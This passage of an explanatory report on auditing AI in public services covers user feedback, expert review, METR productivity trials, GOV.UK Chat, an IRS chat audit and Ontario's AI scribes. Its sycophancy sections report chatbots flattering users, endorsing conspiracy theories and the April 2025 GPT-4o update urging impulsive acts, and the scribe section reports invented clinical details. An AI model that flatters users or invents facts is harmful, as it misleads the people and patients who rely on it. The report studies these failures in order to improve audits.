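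2. A model that has learned from many other people's ratings predicts how this user would rate the rest.
3. The tool shows the topics on which the predicted ratings differ most from the system's scores.
4. The user reads comments on those topics and writes a report with examples.

Seventeen people tried the method on a popular toxicity detection system. They found some problems that formal audits had already reported, and others that had received little attention. The system missed veiled hate, such as remarks that reinforce a stigma without using an offensive word. It also flagged slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed and use among themselves. Specialists could easily have tested for either problem if they had thought of it. The method's weak point is its second step, because a predicted rating may not match the user's own opinion. Users therefore need to read the examples themselves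 before putting them in a report.

User reports are often too vague for developers to act on. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed *WeAudit* to help with this. Users compare the images that an AI system generates from different prompts, discuss their findings with other users and describe the harm in a structured report. In a three-week study, WeAudit helped users notice possible harms and explain them in ways that developers could use. For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst and colleagues (2025) ran a workshop with 17 teenagers, who contributed knowledge from their hobbies, their backgrounds and fast-moving trends that adult auditors might not follow.

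Claimants at the benefits office never see the guidance assistant, so this kind of audit would depend on caseworkers and perhaps advice charities. A caseworker who notices a wrong answer about a fisherman's seasonal income could ask the same question about fruit pickers, ski instructors and exam markers, and attach all the answers to a report. If they are all wrong, the office has found that the assistant has a fault with irregular income in general. The office would still need a random sample of such questions to estimate how often the fault occurs.

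### Objections to relying on experts

The shortage of experts matters more for some purposes than others. A fault that affects one answer in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 random answers, so one attentive caseworker may be enough to discover it. Estimating what experts in general would accept takes more people. METR calculated its margins of error from the variation between code changes, not between maintainers, and four maintainers are too few to represent a profession. With a fixed budget, an auditor who wants such an estimate is usually better off having ten reviewers judge 20 answers each than having two judge 100 each.

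Expert review is also slow. At five minutes an answer, reviewing 200 answers takes about 17 hours, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation takes more work than a standard benchmark. The office can save some of this time because it only has to discover each fault once. After caseworkers have reported several missing deadlines, the specialists can add a question about deadlines to the AI judge's rubric, and the judge can check thousands of answers for that fault. But the judge would still check only for known faults, so the office needs a small expert review after each major update to find new ones.

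The charge that experts are inconsistent is harder to answer, because they often disagree even about good work. But inconsistency alone would affect human and AI work equally, and METR found that maintainers would have merged 68% of the human changes but only between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the same tests. METR points out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human programmers had usually revised their work after comments and the models had not. It still shows that the maintainers were responding to something in the changes that the tests didn't measure.

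Finally, experts' standards may change as AI output becomes common. METR expects that maintainers may review differently once AI writes and reviews more of their code. They might tolerate untidier code if AI systems will maintain it, or become stricter if they receive more changes than they can read. METR thinks it somewhat unlikely that documentation and tidy code will stop mattering, because they become more useful as a project grows. Some changes would be reasonable, so if caseworkers stop minding the assistant's long answers, the office has no reason to insist on shorter ones. But getting used to wrong deadlines would not reduce the harm they do to claimants.

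An auditor can detect a change in reviewers' standards by keeping a fixed set of old answers and mixing some of them into each year's review, preferably for reviewers who haven't seen them before. Suppose caseworkers accept 70% of these answers one year and 85% the next. The answers are the same, so the caseworkers have become more lenient.

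## When does user feedback mislead?

Having experts fill in a detailed form on a random sample of answers is expensive, so most organisations rely on cheaper feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or a short survey at the end of a chat. A good rating from these can mean several things, and one being true does not guarantee that the next is.

| What feedback may report | Question | How it can differ from the next row |
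|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Did you like the answer? | A caseworker enjoys a friendly answer that doesn't help with the claim |
| Perceived usefulness | Did it help you? | The caseworker spots a wrong deadline, but the answer links to the right page |
| Perceived correctness | Do you think it was right? | A new recruit believes a wrong deadline, and the claimant appeals too late |
| Actual benefit | Did the claimant get the right decision sooner? | |

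Researchers have observed all three gaps. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In a trial described below, programmers accepted fewer than 44% of an AI tool's suggestions and still believed it had saved them time. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a small number of people who had acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most went on believing the theories.

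### Who answers, and who doesn't

Very few people use the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant in *Reading Between the Lines*. Over nine weeks, the developers rated 0.6% of turns, and only 2% of conversations contained any rating.

Feedback rates have been higher for public chatbots. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, although users rated only about 5% of the chatbot's messages. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a reported "19% feedback rate" refers to conversations or messages.

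End-of-chat surveys miss people who leave early. In a 2017 chatbot competition described in *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), the system asked users at the end how much they would like to talk to it again. Fewer than half of the conversations got a score, because the other users had already quit.

Low response would matter less if the people who answered were typical. Suppose the benefits office's guidance assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the caseworker and 200 don't. The office could collect ratings in two ways:

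| Method | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, which annoyed users press more often | 2% of 800 = 16 | 10% of 200 = 20 | 16 / 36 = 44% |
| End-of-chat survey, which annoyed users skip | 10% of 800 = 80 | 2% of 200 = 4 | 80 / 84 = 95% |

True satisfaction is 80% in both rows. Waiting for ten times as many ratings would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. If the office knows nothing about the people who didn't respond, it can conclude only that between 8% and 99.6% of the answers were satisfactory from the 84 survey responses.

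The range shrinks as more people respond. If 865 of the 1,000 answers got a rating and 90% of those ratings were good, true satisfaction would be between about 78% and 91%. Response rates this high are possible with a small group of recruited users. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 people who tested an AI system for analysing genetic data submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations.

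An auditor can't assume that user feedback is always biased in the same direction. *WildReward* (2026) looked at 10,000 messages that people sent after a chatbot's reply and found that 17% contained negative feedback and only 1% positive. People often send a follow-up because they need a correction, while satisfied users can simply stop. But in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on an earlier public chatbot, likes were slightly more common than dislikes.

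### Errors that users can't see

Even if everybody responded, the ratings would miss errors that users don't notice. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to judge the reply. Suppose 800 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are correct and caseworkers notice 60 of the 200 wrong ones. If they rate the other 940 answers as correct, the assistant will score 94%. An update that made the wrong answers more convincing would raise the score further.

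Users also make the opposite mistake of rating good answers badly. *WildReward* found users complaining when a chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request. A caseworker might give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because it means turning away a claimant they wanted to help. In *BlenderBot 3*, paid reviewers agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The reviewers weren't always right either, but the figures suggest that a single rating is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

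### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

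Participants rated the supportive replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some participants in the third experiment may have been in the right, so being less willing to apologise wasn't necessarily harmful. But in the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to advice that most readers of the dispute would have called wrong.

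The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones, with no neutral reply, so they don't show whether ratings keep rising as a chatbot becomes more flattering. Two later studies suggest that ratings don't keep rising. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions, such as investments and donations, some with help from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the user was leaning towards. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, users rated it very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Although sycophantic, the ordinary version also made people's answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

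Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. In automated tests in which a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the "objective" version, which had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, was right 82% of the time at the end. The version with no special instructions was right 60% of the time, and the most sycophantic version 9%. But when 200 people discussed public policy with the four versions, they gave the objective one the lowest ratings:

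| Rating out of 5 | Objective version | No special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

The two sycophantic versions did no better than the one with no special instructions. In a separate email-writing experiment, all four versions led to final drafts of similar quality.

These results fit together if people rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them but not higher for extra flattery. Naveed and Fain caution that the objective version may have been rated lower for its tone rather than for disagreeing, and they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. At the benefits office, an assistant that tells caseworkers when they have misread a rule may get worse ratings than one that goes along with the mistake.

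### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

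During one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

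The update looked good in most of the checks before its release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

Some of the experts were worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

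The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-ups, a test that counts thumbs-ups will probably show an improvement even if the answers are no better. An auditor should find out which feedback the supplier used in training and judge the system on a different measure.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that it will:

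- add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks
- block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is experts' impressions and the A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

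People can also misjudge a system's effect on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, which also ran the study of software maintainers described earlier. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

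| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers could estimate time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which is hard to see because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

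The slowdown itself is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the added time runs from 2% to 39%, and the trial covered only experienced developers on large projects they knew well, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2025) considered the slowdown much less robust than its finding that people are bad at estimating their speedup.

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably underestimate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to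 do without it. This is another form of non-response bias, in which the people and tasks that would gain most from AI are missing from the data.

METR believes developers in early 2026 were probably getting more of a speedup than in early 2025, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. So the 19% slowdown shouldn't be used as an estimate for current tools.

Users can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents gave two or more estimates that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

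### What feedback is good for

Feedback is much better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. Soon after the GPT-4o update was released, users complained about a problem that the automated tests had missed. OpenAI still calls a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong, and says real use helps it spot subtle problems its tests don't cover.

Even a low response rate can be enough to reveal a rare error. Suppose the guidance assistant answers 100,000 questions a year and 50 of its answers contain a particular serious error. If caseworkers have a 2% chance of reporting each one, there is a 64% chance that the office will receive at least one report. A random sample of 300 answers has only a 14% chance of including the error. This comparison assumes that caseworkers can recognise the error, so the office still needs experts to look for mistakes that caseworkers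 wouldn't notice.

Users' messages can reveal more than their thumbs ratings. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched 1,000 multi-turn conversations from each of two public collections and found feedback in 454 of one set and 485 of the other. Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect satisfaction or frustration in developers' messages. It detected one or the other in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. When two people checked samples, they agreed with 85% of the messages the model had labelled negative and 69% of those it had labelled positive. The labels are accurate enough to help an auditor choose which conversations to read, but the share of messages labelled negative doesn't measure the AI system's error rate.

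### How to get more reliable answers

Specific questions leave less room for a general impression to affect the reply:

| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| Was the answer helpful? | Did you use it without changing anything? |
| Was it correct? | Which page of the guidance did you check it against? |
| Did it save you time? | When did you start and finish this claim? |

To answer the last question, the office also needs to know how long caseworkers took on similar claims without the assistant, ideally claims chosen at random. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. METR asked survey respondents in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. An office that wants to compare this year's feedback with last year's should keep the questions the same.

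Asking users for feedback again once they know the outcome also helps. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, along with ratings from users who chose to give feedback. Conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs or decisions got more thumbs-ups than average. According to The Decoder, ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice, for example by sending a message that Claude had written, except that users who had come to believe something false still gave good ratings. A follow-up survey therefore needs to tell people the outcome. If a claimant wins an appeal, the office could show the caseworker the tribunal's decision alongside the assistant's original answer and ask whether the answer contributed to the mistake.

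Finally, the office can have specialists check a sample that includes answers nobody rated. Suppose that in the end-of-chat survey, the 80 good ratings all went to correct answers and the 4 bad ratings all went to wrong ones. Specialists mark all 84 answers and confirm the ratings. They then mark a random 100 of the 916 unrated answers and find 79 correct. The estimate for all 1,000 answers is (80 + 0.79 × 916) / 1,000, or about 80%, which is the true figure. If the specialists had found many of the 80 well-rated answers wrong, the office would know that its caseworkers were trusting answers they should have checked.

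## What have audits of AI in public services found?

Three recent cases have enough detail to show what went wrong and why: a UK chatbot that answers questions about government services, a US tax agency's chat service, and AI tools that write doctors' notes in Ontario.

### How the UK tests GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat works much like the benefits office's guidance assistant, but is for the public. It links to the source pages under each answer. The Government Digital Service built the first prototype in July 2023 and judges each version on six criteria: groundedness, relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability (consistent performance and answers), and reputational safety (avoiding inappropriate or inaccurate content).

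Each change to the chatbot is supposed to improve at least one of the six without making another worse. The team checks this in three ways. In automated tests, an AI judge scores answers to a fixed set of questions. In manual evaluation, specialists read and mark real conversations. In live monitoring, software flags possible problems for a person to review.

The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the chatbot's official transparency record from October 2025, adds that the automated tests pair users' questions with ideal answers. The AI judge checks for wrong or missing facts and scores relevance and groundedness. For the manual marking, the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes bringing in experts from HMRC, the UK tax authority, and comparing the chatbot's answers with examples written by content designers.

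This is mostly an internal audit, since the organisation that built the chatbot also runs the tests. Outsiders can't repeat the automated tests because the ideal answers aren't public. A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the chatbot's effectiveness "is assessed through structured user testing and independent evaluation". The minister didn't name the independent evaluator or give a score in the reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

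The team has run three pilots with members of the public, each with a different version:

| | 2023 pilot | 2024 web pilot | 2025 app pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Users | Up to 1,000, by invitation | 10,136 | 641 |
| Answers reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 157 | 576 | 45 |

### What does 90% accuracy mean?

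The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets every standard GOV.UK applies to its published pages. Many of the answers that fail address only part of the question.

This is a demanding standard, so the 10% of answers counted as inaccurate are not all false. But a single score for accuracy and completeness doesn't show how serious the failures are. A chatbot would score 90% whether ten in every 100 answers were incomplete or ten were false, and someone deciding whether to release it would want to know which.

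The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions that are within its scope. If this rate and the accuracy rate apply to the same questions, then of every 100 people with a suitable question, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get no answer. The 76% benchmark has no matching answer rate, so some of the rise in accuracy could have come from refusing more of the hard questions. However, the team has tried to reduce refusals. After the web pilot, it taught the chatbot to ask for clarification, because people who phrased a question ambiguously sometimes got no answer.

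Sampling error is probably a minor concern, because a score from the 1,338 answers the team reviewed in the app pilot would have a margin of error of less than two points. The marking is harder to assess, because the score combines verdicts from experts and automated tools, and the published accounts don't report how often the two agree or whether the team corrected for the AI judge's mistakes.

The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify because the team changed several things at once. The language model changed twice. The 2023 version processed whole pages and couldn't answer some questions because the relevant page was too long, so the team split pages into sections. The team also changed the search to favour current, authoritative pages, rewrote the model's instructions and added a step that identifies the type of question.

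The comparisons with other systems are vague because neither source names its benchmarks. The transparency record says the chatbot was beating industry standards. The account from five months later says its accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks and above that of popular consumer assistants on questions about government. The comparison with existing services is more useful. According to the transparency record, the web pilot found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to searching the site.

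### Were users more satisfied when accuracy improved?

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that nearly 70% of survey respondents in the 2023 pilot found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts who marked a sample of the answers concluded that they weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK. In the app pilot, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Accuracy had apparently improved a lot between the pilots, but satisfaction had barely changed.

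One explanation is that users can't tell how accurate the answers are. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) gives some direct evidence. Some people in its research thought the answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, or that they would spot any mistake. After the team rewrote its warnings, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. That was much higher than before, although the team had also changed how it asked about this.

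However, the second survey was too small to show that satisfaction is unrelated to accuracy. In it, 29 of 45 respondents (64%) were satisfied, and the 95% confidence interval is 50% to 77%. For the 157 responses in 2023, the interval is 57% to 72%. Satisfaction could therefore have risen by about 15 points, as much as accuracy did, or fallen by about 16.

The people and the circumstances also differed. The app pilot's users had installed a test version of the app on an iPhone, and the survey covers only 7% of them. By then many people had used other chatbots and may have expected more. The team says the latest models are more powerful but slower, so slower replies could have cancelled out some of the benefit of better answers. The chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, and people in a separate test were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies.

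Auditors can test whether satisfaction reflects accuracy by comparing each person's rating with an expert's verdict on the answers that person received. The web pilot collected the data for this comparison, since the team analysed 576 surveys and reviewed the 2,135 questions the respondents had asked. If people who got wrong answers were as satisfied as people who got right ones, satisfaction would be a poor guide to accuracy.

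The government has nevertheless used these surveys to promote the chatbot. *Government's experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*, a press release announcing the 2024 pilot, said that earlier trials "showed strong user satisfaction as over two-thirds found it helpful" and that accuracy had improved since then. But the two-thirds figure measured usefulness, not satisfaction, and it came from 157 users of a version that experts had judged too inaccurate.

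### What has happened since the launch?

GOV.UK Chat became available in the government's app on 26 March 2026 and officially launched on 14 May. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, but only about 7,800 people had used the chatbot in the weeks after the soft launch. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says the chatbot was performing as well as it had in the recent pilot but gives no score. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) still called the chatbot experimental and described a screen that warns new users about mistakes, but gave no newer accuracy figure.

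The most useful outside evidence comes from tax specialists. For the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), they asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in May. Three of the answers show the range:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to file a tax return? | The amount is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors could require a return | Correct and useful |
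| Is capital gains tax due if someone gives a house to their sister? | No | Wrong, because the tax rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due |
| Does someone with a £33,000 pension have to repay their winter heating payment? | No, followed by advice to check the income threshold | Potentially misleading, because the £35,000 threshold applies to all taxable income and not only to the pension |

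The last answer would be hard to grade. An assessor who reads to the end might pass it because it includes advice to check and a link to the right page, but the specialists thought there was a real risk that a pensioner with other income would stop reading after "No" and be misled.

They found accuracy below 90%, but gave no percentage and pointed out that their sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Their result doesn't contradict the official score, because the chatbot could be less accurate on tax and still average 90% overall. If 30% of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 80% of those right, it would need about 94% on everything else to average 90%. A weakness in tax would matter more than most, since the Government Digital Service lists tax among the subjects people have asked about most since the soft launch.

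The two groups may also have checked answers against different sources. The official assessors use the guidance on GOV.UK, while tax specialists use their own knowledge of the tax rules. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an account of the same test in the British professional magazine *The Tax Adviser*, notes that the chatbot doesn't draw on HMRC's manuals. An answer could match everything the chatbot is allowed to read and still omit something a tax adviser considers essential. Separate accuracy scores for each subject would help, particularly if specialists from outside government did some of the marking.

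### The US tax agency's chat services

In June 2026, TIGTA published its audit of the chat services that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs for people who owe tax or have overdue returns. People start with a chatbot and can move to a live chat with an employee if they need more help. The chatbot recognises certain topics and returns replies that staff wrote in advance, rather than generating its own. Much of the audit concerns the live chats, so many of its findings are about people and record-keeping, but the same measurement faults would mislead someone auditing an AI system.

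The inspectors examined statistical reports from February 2023 to December 2024, interviewed managers, read transcripts of 40 employees' chats and tried the chatbot themselves. They found that the IRS counted chats and waiting times but had no performance measures to judge them against. The IRS had still claimed in a 2023 plan that expanded live chat features were saving time, and in an internal document it credited chatbots with reducing phone calls. It made live chat permanent in June 2025. TIGTA concluded that the IRS couldn't substantiate its claims because it had never analysed how well the services performed.

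The available figures were also unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although managers said the system allowed no more than three. Of more than 16,000 records of possible overlapping chats, 193 showed four or more at once. IRS technical staff suggested that employees were forgetting to close finished chats, which made the chats appear to last longer than they did. But the system closes forgotten chats after four hours, so an employee would have to start about 150 an hour to have 603 open. Something else must have been wrong, and by December 2025 the IRS and its supplier hadn't found the cause.

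A figure of 603 simultaneous chats is obviously implausible, but a false figure of two or three could easily go unnoticed. The IRS says it changed the system in April 2025 so that employees could handle only one chat at a time, but reports for that autumn still showed 23 employees apparently handling between 2 and 11 at once.

The records of how chats ended had a different problem, which was the definition of success:

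| How the chat ended | How the IRS counted it | Number, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| The employee dealt with the question or referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS | Resolved | 290,181 |
| The employee told the taxpayer to phone the collection line | Unresolved | 81,377 |
| Someone left or lost the connection | Unresolved | 127,288 |
| The taxpayer left before reaching an employee | Not counted | 136,838 |

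A chat counted as a success if the employee sent the taxpayer to another department, but as a failure if the employee sent them to the collection phone line, even though the taxpayer still needed an answer in both cases. Leaving out people who never reached an employee also raises the IRS's resolution rate from 46% to 58%, by the figures in the table. The share of people who got an answer was probably lower than 46%, but it can't be calculated because the records don't separate answers from referrals.

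Even these percentages are approximate. The reports contained 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats, because employees sometimes chose several outcomes or none. Managers knew that the totals didn't match but hadn't investigated. TIGTA also concluded that unresolved chats had increased, from 119,184 in 2023 to 226,319 in 2024, but the 2023 figure has no data for January, and the increase could partly reflect a rise in the total number of chats.

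User feedback couldn't fill the gap. The IRS hadn't offered a survey after live chats since September 2022. The chatbot asked people two questions, then told them, "We are collecting the information to help improve our service." When the inspectors asked for the results, officials said they neither collected nor reviewed the replies.

In March 2025, the inspectors tested the chatbot by following 206 routes through its menus and typing 53 terms into its search box.

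| Part of the chatbot | Tested | Problems found | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus | 206 routes | 29 (14%) | Broken links, or a tax form with no instructions for completing it |
| Search box | 53 terms | 44 (83%) | No recognition of "Debit Card", or a reply made of programming code |

The chatbot showed only a few faults when tested through its menus but hardly worked when tested through its search box, so an audit of either one alone would have missed the difference. The Spanish version had no search box. The search box failed on 83% of the 53 terms tested, including some ordinary ones that people might well use. These terms weren't a random sample of what taxpayers typed, so the failure rate for real searches may not have been 83%.

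The audit also found that 24 of the 40 employees had worked on several chats at once, which could lead them to send one taxpayer's details to another. The inspectors read the transcripts to look for overlapping chats and didn't assess the advice, so the audit doesn't establish how often employees gave correct answers. It does show that the IRS didn't know whether live chat was helping people.

The IRS agreed with all nine recommendations. It says it has repaired the chatbot's broken links and inadequate replies. It has also asked its supplier to add a Spanish search box and to let people write comments in the chatbot's survey. Its promises about measurement are weaker. It was advised to set performance standards, but it plans to look at its data, identify possible measures and then make its own recommendations.

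### Ontario's AI note-takers

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft notes for patients' records. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 scribe suppliers for doctors and other health workers to choose from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the agency chose these suppliers.

Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from two health organisations compared the notes with what the recordings contained. The Auditor General's staff didn't test the scribes again. They read the evaluators' comments and counted the approved systems with each kind of error:

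| Error | Approved systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 of 20 | Blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned |
| Incorrect information | 12 of 20 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
| Missing information in at least one test | 17 of 20 | Key details about the patient's mental health |
| Missing information across both tests | 6 of 20 | Key details about the patient's mental health |

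All 20 systems made at least one kind of error. Press reports give different numbers for missing information because the Auditor General gives both 17 and 6. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) used 17, while a diagram in the audit shows 6. Some of the invented details were potentially dangerous. Some notes said "no masses found" although the recordings contained no discussion of masses, and a later doctor might assume that somebody had checked.

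These counts come from two consultations, which are far too few to estimate how often a scribe makes mistakes or to say which scribe is best. A system that makes a serious error in 10% of consultations has an 81% chance of getting through two without one. The results for different systems also aren't independent, because every system processed the same recordings. A single drug name that was hard to hear could account for many of the 12 systems that got the drug wrong.

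However, the test conditions favoured the suppliers. Supply Ontario didn't ask to see the scribes working live. Suppliers signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. The Auditor General found no proof that anyone did this, but noted that the test couldn't rule it out.

### Why inaccurate scribes passed

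The evaluators had recorded the errors before Supply Ontario approved the suppliers. The errors made little difference because of how the agency added up the scores:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent security report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
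| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria, including others not shown | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A supplier needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion at this stage, so accurate notes were optional. An average approved supplier that had scored zero for accuracy would still have passed with 393 points. A province may have good reasons to prefer local firms, but this system made a presence in Ontario close to essential. A supplier with no points for it would have needed full marks for everything else to reach 371.

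The agency accepted much of the other evidence without checking it. In an earlier stage, suppliers simply declared that their systems met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside security report or certificate, and five submitted no threat or privacy assessments. Suppliers had to describe their controls for bias but did not have to provide test results, so a scribe that transcribes some accents poorly could have scored well if its supplier described the controls well.

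Two Ontario doctors argue in *If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate) that this reliance on suppliers' word is a more important finding than the invented details. They and their colleagues had been assured that approved scribes met the province's requirements. If nobody had verified this, a doctor who chose from the approved list had less protection than the list implied.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight, saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That defence is weak for accuracy, because the mandatory stage relied on suppliers' own declarations. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, require results from bias tests and consider live demonstrations.

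### Does a doctor's review answer the criticism?

One of the critics' two main objections to the audit is that the tests date from 2024 and the technology has since improved. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, said the audit describes how the province bought the scribes, not how doctors use them now. This is a fair criticism of the error counts, and current systems probably do better. But nobody in the debate offered new test results for the 20 approved products. Supply Ontario could get them by testing the current versions on new recordings with an evaluator in the room.

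The other objection is that doctors are supposed to check every note. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) quotes several who do. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, corrected a note that said a patient from Iran was from Iraq, and another that said a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week didn't drink. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared reviewing a scribe's work to checking a medical student's notes.

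An error in a scribe's draft harms nobody if the doctor corrects it. However, the simulated test measured only the drafts, and a few doctors' accounts aren't enough to show how many errors remain after review. The Auditor General also found that guidelines called for doctors to check the notes, but the scribes didn't require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to find out whether future scribes could require confirmation. This would create a record, but a busy doctor could confirm a note without reading it carefully.

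The audit didn't measure the benefits of scribes, which may be large. Glauser cites a study of five US medical centres in which scribes were associated with 16 minutes less paperwork for every eight hours of patient care. In another study, which covered 263 physicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. These findings are good reasons to want scribes, but they don't help a doctor choose an accurate one.

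### Which faults came from the AI?

Each case combined faults in the system, in the measurements and in what people did with the results:

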